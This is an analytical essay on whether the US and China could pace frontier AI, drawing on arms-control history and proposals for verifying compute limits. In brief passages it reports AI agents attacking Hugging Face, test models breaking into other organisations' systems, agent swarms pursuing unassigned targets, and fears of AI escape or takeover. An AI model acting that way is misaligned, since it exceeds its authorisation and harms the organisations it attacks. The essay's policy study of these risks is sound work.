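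News that a Chinese model nearly matches the best American one is dangerous if a few months' lead would decide the contest, and much less so if it wouldn't. Information about the danger of AI is more likely to help, since it may correct the kind of low estimate of the risk that prevents a joint pause in Roussel and colleagues' model.

The two kinds of information are hard to separate, though. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such a briefing would show both how badly control can fail and what American agents can do.

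### What the governments say

In July 2025 each government published an AI plan. The American one, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, compares competition in AI to the space race and says the United States must win. It calls for less regulation, more data centres, tighter enforcement of export controls and resistance to Chinese influence in international bodies. It also supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which followed three days later, presents AI as a shared project. It favours a central role for the United Nations, open-source technology, help for developing countries and joint work on safety.

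Each government's plan suits its position. A country that is ahead has reason to protect its lead, and a country cut off from the best chips has reason to praise openness, so the difference in tone is weak evidence of what either government would do if it were ahead.

The statements of 2026 follow the same pattern. Donald Trump said in September that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times when he spoke at the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has asked for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

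Each side also blames the other. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China replied that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the clearest statement of how beliefs about China drive US policy. "We can't pause," he said on 8 September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government in a trust game would say this if it distrusted its rival. A government in a prisoner's dilemma might also say it, as an excuse for what it would do anyway. If China did pause, the first government would pause too and the second would not, and Bessent's remark doesn't show which the US would do.

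American policy has been more cautious than these speeches. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for frontier models. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions cost American companies money and didn't apply to Chinese open-weight models, so Beijing might have seen them as a costly signal. But the rules are secret, so Beijing can't tell whether they restrain development or only control who gets access.

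Shortly before Bessent spoke, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, said that negotiators should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should first prove, with third-party audits, that its rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress considers the second demand mostly met. That assessment is generous, because the Center's best example of an audit requirement is an Illinois law under which audits don't begin until January 2028.

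### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem intent on reaching superintelligence before the United States. They see no public sign of such an effort, and neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied the idea of a US-China race to superintelligence and considers it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors have an interest in promoting it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that OpenAI used a March 2025 submission on what the American plan for AI should include to warn the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

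Other evidence suggests greater Chinese ambition. Xi wants China to lead the world in AI, and the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. China's smaller projects may also reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition, and most of the evidence fits either reading.

| Evidence | If China is racing | If China is not racing |
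|---|---|---|
| Companies give models away | They win users while they are behind | A state wouldn't give away a decisive weapon |
| Projects are smaller than American ones | Export controls leave too few chips | Superintelligence isn't a priority |
| Company leaders talk of superintelligence | They share the state's goal | They want investors and staff |
| Xi calls for human control | He hopes to slow the United States | The Party fears anything it can't control |

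The claim that China is racing to build superintelligence remains unproven. It would be more persuasive if China had concentrated its scarce chips in one secret project. Outsiders have no good evidence that it has, though they would probably miss such a project. On the public record, China is trying to catch up in AI generally.

Under either reading, the two countries could push each other to escalate. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may start should it conclude that the United States is. Abiri finds that officials and companies in both countries cite the rival to argue against regulation at home. If one government removes safeguards for this reason, it strengthens the case for deregulation in the other country.

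### What moves a government

Incidents have had the most visible effect so far. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under internal testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and members of Congress demanded hearings.

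Expert warnings carry more weight when the experts would lose out if they were believed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in late July, a number that later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to control how fast it advances, but they did not specify how pacing would work. Many of their careers and savings depend on rapid progress, so the letter is harder to dismiss than a warning from outside the industry.

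Pressure from companies can push Washington toward competition with China or away from it. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, but objections from American technology companies seem to have dissuaded it. The industry once cited China as a reason to move quickly, but several of its leaders now want to slow down.

Elections put direct pressure on Washington but not on Beijing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But voters who worry about jobs or data centres' electricity use may be satisfied with domestic laws and never ask for a treaty. China's leaders mainly want to stay in power. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party fears a rogue system from an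 American laboratory more than one from a Chinese laboratory, which would give it a selfish reason to negotiate.

### The calls of September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents pursued targets that nobody had assigned. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

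The essay proposes three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

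Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Other leaders responded within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators similar access, while Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times). None of the four set a speed limit or a date, or named a model that their company would not train, so their statements about pace were opinions. The access for evaluators was a real concession, and outsiders would need something like it to check any later limit.

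Critics saw Amodei's plan as self-interested. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Whatever Amodei's motives, his essay was badly suited to reassuring China. He wrote that global pacing would require Chinese cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. That policy may be sensible, but Beijing would have to trust a slowdown proposed by someone who wants to preserve the American lead.

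Neither government accepted the proposal. Trump played down the calls for his administration to slow AI and repeatedly warned that regulation could let China overtake. In Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development and said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Guo did not say in his short reply whether China would slow down if the United States did. The state-run *Global Times* was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Yet Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing the next day that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI.

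Supporters of pacing have given two main answers to Bessent's objection. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the United States has about nine times China's compute, which matters more than a few months' lead in research. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. If so, the United States could slow down alone without giving up much. But if Kydd is right, a slowdown that sacrifices so little would do little to convince Beijing of American goodwill. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

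Support for pacing within the United States is also fragile. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote in November that it was rising and falling by the week and that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Some supporters will probably drop out once someone proposes a specific limit, because a vague idea is easier to endorse.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, that rapid progress on governance may come only after a disaster. They consider binding coordination close to impossible at present, because the United States and China both put national advantage first and governments lack the expertise to check what companies do. A financial collapse, a massacre by autonomous weapons or a loss of control could make inaction too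 damaging to continue. They don't expect a crisis to be enough by itself, because governments would also have to see it as a shared problem, accept someone's authority to respond, and have both aligned incentives and institutions ready to act.

The precedents are weaker than they look. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the victims, but the conventions put no limits on reactors. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to Basel III, a set of banking standards that have no legal force until countries write them into law. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 mainly strengthened national agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. In none of these cases did rivals give up a technology they thought might decide the balance of power.

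Governments have also changed course without a catastrophe. The paper, published in March 2026, described an administration that wanted to shield its AI industry from any regulation. Within six months that administration was restricting the release of frontier models. It acted after alarming advances in hacking ability and, later, a series of incidents that killed nobody. This was a domestic change, which is much easier than a treaty, but it shows that the American position can move.

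A crisis can also speed up a race. Although the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 harmed no one, the United States responded by expanding its missile programme and creating a new space agency. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, but it also strengthened Moscow's determination never to be so outgunned again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by 1970.

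Which effect is stronger probably depends on what governments learn from the event. An accident in which a laboratory loses control of its own AI system raises their estimate of how much harm a catastrophe would do, which favours a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model. A successful AI attack on a rival's power grid or missile defences raises their estimate of how much they would gain by winning, which favours a race. A system that escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese infrastructure might favour either, because Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings between the two governments. Beijing's decision in such a case could depend on whether Washington called first and whether Beijing believed the warning.

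## Why arms control between rivals is rare

Two governments can both want to limit their weapons and still fail to agree. Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies, such as a cap on the number of missiles each may have. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. That count is generous because it includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

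The rarity of arms control is puzzling because arms races are wasteful. Two rivals with 100 missiles each are in much the same position as two rivals with ten each, but together they have paid for 180 more missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. Fear of cheating is part of the explanation, but rivals may also disagree about terms, expect the balance of power to change, or worry about what inspectors would see.

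### Agreeing on terms

Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out this stage because it offers only one form of restraint. A real treaty could set limits at many levels, and each side would prefer different ones.

When rivals expect to deal with each other for many years, an agreement is easier to enforce, because a country that cheats would lose many years of cooperation. But the agreement is also harder to reach, because its terms will last longer and each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. Suppose two countries each get a benefit of 2 a year while they race. A deal would give 6 a year to the country that got its preferred terms and 4 to the other. A country that holds out for a year instead of accepting 4 loses 2. If its rival then gives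 in, it gains an extra 2 in every remaining year, and if not, it can still settle for 4. If the deal would cover ten years, holding out is worthwhile when the rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of giving in. If it would cover three years, the chance has to be more than one in two. If both countries hold out, they keep racing, even though either version of the deal would be better for both.

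Fearon thinks this happened in the 1950s. American officials said they couldn't trust a treaty without inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was sure that inspectors would spy. But John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had another reason to avoid a deal. He wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that this advantage "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official could make the same argument about compute today.

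It is hard to tell how often disagreement over terms is the main obstacle. As Fearon acknowledges, governments rarely start serious talks about a deal they think they can't enforce, so a study of actual negotiations will overstate the importance of such disagreement.

### When power is about to shift

A deal also has to survive changes in the balance of power. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a state that is weak now but expects to become strong. It would promise its rival generous terms in return for peace, but once it is strong it can demand better terms, and no court can hold it to its promise. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage, even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength.

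If both states care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war in the simplest case is

g × (1 − d) > d

where g is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and d is the fraction of the stakes that a war would destroy. If d is 0.2, g has to be above 0.25. The two can still make a deal if the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40% to 60%, but not if it is about to go from 40% to 70%. Tingley likewise finds that war becomes more likely as the future matters more, because the declining state has more to lose by waiting.

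If a war would destroy half the stakes or more, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy the condition, since g can't be greater than 1. This is reassuring about nuclear war, but Powell's reasoning applies to any way of locking in an advantage that destroys some of the stakes, and sabotaging a data centre would destroy far less than a war. A state that expected its rival to pull far ahead within months would have little reason to rely on the rival's promise to share the benefits later.

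### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see more than whether the state is complying. They have to see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government is tempted to attack the state they are inspecting.

Suppose country B has promised not to build a certain weapon, and country A inspects B's sites. The deal is worth 10 to each country. B gets 16 if it cheats without A noticing and 4 if A notices. If A attacks, it gets 6 with no inspections and more as its inspectors learn more. These numbers are invented. The table compares an isolated site with one next to other military secrets.

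| Chance that A catches B cheating | B's payoff from cheating | A's payoff from attacking (isolated site) | A's payoff from attacking (site near secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 11.2 | 8 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 10 | 14 |
| 100% | 4 | 11 | 16 |

B keeps its promise if cheating is worth no more than 10, so A needs at least a 50% chance of catching it. A keeps the peace if attacking is worth no more than 10. At the isolated site, inspections with a 50% to 80% chance of catching B meet both conditions. At the site near secrets, A is tempted to attack once that chance rises above 40%. Inspections good enough to stop B from cheating would therefore tempt A to attack, so no deal is possible there.

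Satellites can solve this problem. If they gave A a 50% chance of catching B without inspectors, attacking would still be worth only 6 and the deal would work at either site. A larger gain from cheating makes the problem worse. If undetected cheating were worth 34 instead of 16, A would need an 80% chance of catching B, which is the most that even the isolated site allows. Likewise, if winning the AI race brought a large advantage, an agreement would require more intrusive inspections.

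Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from case studies of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They find that rivals made deals only when they could check compliance from outside or when inspections would reveal little beyond compliance. Between the wars, for example, the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were impossible to hide. They never limited air forces, because civilian aircraft and factories were easy to convert to military use. Inspections could have helped, but Britain didn't want to reveal how low its military stocks were.

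The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but this doesn't mean that the trade-off between transparency and security caused 40% of failures. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that rivals would always reach a deal without the trade-off is too strong, because their model has one side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which rules out the deadlock over terms that Fearon describes.

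A state may refuse inspections for reasons other than hiding weapons, as Iraq did. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, because Saddam feared that the United States would use what it learned to overthrow him. The CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

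### How the treaties fared

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would have inspectors, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The Baruch Plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

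*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the failure, including secrecy, American domestic politics and a Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. Powell's problem also applied, since Moscow would have had to stop its own work and trust a rival that still had the bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was easier for the superpowers to accept because it mainly limited other countries. Washington and Moscow wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while states without them wanted civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the non-nuclear states' civilian facilities. Most members have complied, but Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War, and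 North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and the nuclear powers have kept their weapons.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. If so, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent for a deal between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI away from others, but a poor one for a deal to limit their own AI.

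The superpowers did limit themselves in 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Soviet Union wanted to stop American missile defences, and the United States wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, and a companion agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time.

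The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance with SALT. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the success of SALT, since talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Fearon agrees that satellites made serious talks possible, but says the main difficulty after that was agreeing on which missiles to count and what limits to set. These accounts are compatible, because a government has little reason to negotiate over limits it can't check.

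Both sides largely kept to the limits. The one clear exception was a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 had broken the ABM Treaty. The United States legally withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The launcher freeze had a more basic weakness. It didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking it. A cap on AI training compute could fail in a similar way if developers learned to get more capability from the same compute.

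Satellites couldn't reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Moscow wanted American missiles out of Western Europe, and Washington wanted to get rid of the Soviet missiles aimed at the region. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and any place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Negotiators eventually settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid incompetence.

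Vaynman adds that each government had become less sure that the other was hostile, which made a well-monitored deal worth the risk. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2019.

That five-year delay fits a complaint from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible with rivals that want to overturn the existing order. The INF Treaty is strong evidence against this, since it eliminated a whole class of missiles before it collapsed.

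The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 better supports the sceptics. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 because it saw little military use for them, and it wanted others to do the same. After joining, the Soviet Union hid its growing weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. An attempt to add inspections to the convention failed in 2001, when the United States objected that they wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets.

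This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but their theory doesn't explain why the parties signed the convention. The most likely reason is that the United States thought it was giving up little and so didn't insist on being able to detect cheating.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a much better record than arms control. The United States wanted deep cuts, European producers wanted smaller ones, and developing countries wanted more time and financial help. Members report their production and consumption, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the atmosphere. Every UN member has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one of these chemicals and later traced them largely to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the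 Chinese authorities cracked down. Compliance was easier than in arms control because companies had substitutes to sell, and a country that cheated would gain some money but no military power.

### What carries over to AI

AI has one clear advantage over many past subjects of arms control in that few countries and companies lead the field. The United States and China could do a great deal on their own, as the superpowers did in 1972.

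Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, and a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship was. But a single chip is small and gives off no radiation that would help inspectors find it. The wide range in Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling into China suggests that outsiders can't yet count chips well.

AI's commercial value is a serious obstacle to arms control. In principle, the interwar powers could have made air and land forces easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military, but no government would have accepted such a ban. Banning all large AI training runs would likewise remove the need to distinguish peaceful projects from military ones, but it would also mean giving up whatever those runs would have produced. The Montreal Protocol is of limited use as a precedent because AI, unlike the chemicals the treaty restricted, has no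 safer substitute that does the same work.

Software is also easy to copy. A state that steals a missile design still needs a factory to build the missile, but it can use a stolen AI model right away if it has suitable chips. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, which a state can grow from a small sample. The Biological Weapons Convention has the worst record of the treaties above.

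Finally, AI changes quickly. A navy that spotted an illegal battleship had years to respond. If an AI system can go from harmless to decisive in months, inspectors have to work faster, and the shifts in power that worry Powell become more likely.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to the review, critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, changes fast and belongs mostly to private companies. They also note that experts disagree about AI's dangers, whereas after Hiroshima nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb does. Many of them therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

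Hatz replies that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid repeating old mistakes and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history. But having a precedent in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which was never implemented, doesn't make a bold proposal more likely to work.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a more precise objection in the 2025 volume from RAND and Perry World House. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost identical and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. States could accept nuclear inspections because inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. But an inspector who examined an AI model's algorithms, training data and uses might learn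 both military and commercial secrets. This is a strong argument against limits on what AI software does, but a weaker one against limits on compute, which inspectors might check without seeing the models.

They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinct from civilian AI, with watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks. Governments have made such distinctions before. Long-range missiles and space rockets were first launched from similar sites, but by the 1970s the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened silos and left their space rockets above ground. The cartel could make military competition more predictable. But a state could cheat by leaving off the watermark, and auditors would then need the kind of access that Vaynman and Volpe think states will refuse. The cartel also wouldn't prevent a company from losing control of a civilian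 system.

In the same volume, Fearon disputes that AI will transform the military balance as nuclear weapons did. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never test in full. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon therefore sees little reason for governments to panic about coming second. If he is right, g in Powell's condition is small, at least between nuclear powers, and a deal is more feasible than the advocates of racing suppose. But governments will act on their own estimates of g, which may be higher.

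Fearon worries more that AI will help terrorists make biological and chemical weapons. The United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this, much as Washington and Moscow had in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But Fearon expects cooperation to be far harder than it was then, because the same AI tools have enormous benefits for medicine and science, and forbidden biological work is difficult to detect. In the chapter, Fearon takes no position on the danger that AI systems will escape human control.

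## Verifying an AI agreement and making it last

Inspectors can measure compute, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, but counting chips is only part of verification. A government that had agreed to limit its AI development would also want to know where its rival's chips were, what they were being used for, and whether anyone was secretly working on an algorithm that needed fewer chips.

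### What inspectors would check

The simplest way to check chips is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that governments could start doing this immediately if they let each other's inspectors in. Inspectors could visit less often if chips reported their own location, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories make them.

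Undeclared data centres are a harder problem. Intelligence agencies can look for unusual power use, trace chip sales and listen to whistleblowers, but a government that has no secret data centres can't prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists this among the main difficulties of verifying an AI agreement.

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can work out the largest training run it could have done. The usual measure is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice, so 10,000 of them running for 90 days could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But the operator might have used the chips for those 90 days to answer customers' questions (inference), which most proposals would allow.

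One way to tell training a model from running it for customers is to measure how much data the chips exchange. During training, the chips constantly send each other corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections is about a terabyte, while a written answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, sending one set would take about 28 hours. The limit would barely affect chatbots, but it would affect services that produce video. It may also become less useful over time, because researchers are developing training methods that exchange far less data.

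Research is the hardest thing to check because no instrument can detect an idea, and a better algorithm may fill only a page of notes. Inspectors can still interview researchers and reward whistleblowers.

### Checking without seeing everything

A data centre's records contain trade secrets and customers' private data, so its owner won't readily hand them over. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a device that would copy all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and calculate a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data is. The inspecting country would keep the time-stamped hashes and could later ask the owner to show that its declared work matched them.

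*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains a scheme for checking the records. The owner stores them, and the inspecting country picks some at random. The owner then has to put those records into a sealed computer system, which reruns the work and releases only an answer in a format agreed in advance. The answer might confirm that an approved model was answering customers. The owner has to trust that the system releases nothing else, and the inspecting country that its answers are accurate.

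A small random sample of records is usually enough to detect large-scale cheating, because such cheating leaves many false records. If 1% of a site's records were false, a random check of 300 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on such sampling to keep costs low. Its fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but these are not yet practical for large models.

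Nobody has shown that the full system works in a large data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open engineering questions, such as whether a fibre-optic signal is still strong enough after a tap splits it, and whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. Cankaya proposes starting with a demonstration at a site that only does inference.

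The optimistic estimates assume a much larger effort than today's. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, inspectors could check some agreements with existing hardware, and could check rules for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. But the field is tiny. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a 2026 workshop, started by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people from companies, universities and think tanks tried to work out what to build.

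### A draft agreement to halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would halt the advance of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The institute thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving the control problem and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse.

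The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs are unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The ban is strict enough to prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that anyone can download and that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed given above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, so an unmonitored cluster of legal size poses little threat to the ban. But it would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether someone had passed that level without approval.

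Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to check. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be a sign of banned research.

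An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other states with influence over AI might join later. Members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

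The draft concentrates on training because it aims to stop AI development before anyone builds a system that is dangerous to run. That focus may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues say that if AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures. Ten months later, Amodei warned that AI was increasingly able to help build its successors.

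### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Development continues under a shared ceiling until 2035, when both countries pause with AI at the level of the best human experts. Development resumes in 2040.

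Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the deal would work between governments that expect each other to cheat. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres where each side could send auditors. The plan estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers have customer records. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop and has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

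Under the plan, companies would keep training and selling AI below the ceiling, which would rise at the same time and rate in the United States and China. They would have to publish their research, but customers' conversations would stay private. Each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

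Alexander gives several reasons for a deadline. Arms control agreements tend to lapse, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did in 2026. Hidden chips might eventually be enough to build something dangerous. And if chips and algorithms keep improving, a university laboratory might one day be able to train a dangerous system, and inspecting large data centres would then no longer help.

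| | Draft agreement (November 2025) | Plan A (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress until it is safe to resume | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 |
| Training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, monitored above 10^22 | Allowed under a shared ceiling, then a five-year pause |
| Chips | Groups above 16 H100s only in monitored facilities | Nearly all in licensed, audited data centres |
| Research | Restricted | Published |
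| Joint decisions | Executive Council | Governments settle problems as they arise |
| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then possible disruption | Destruction of the newer data centres |
| Technology still needed | Tamper-resistant checks built into chips; inspectors on site until then | Equipment that monitors what data centres do |

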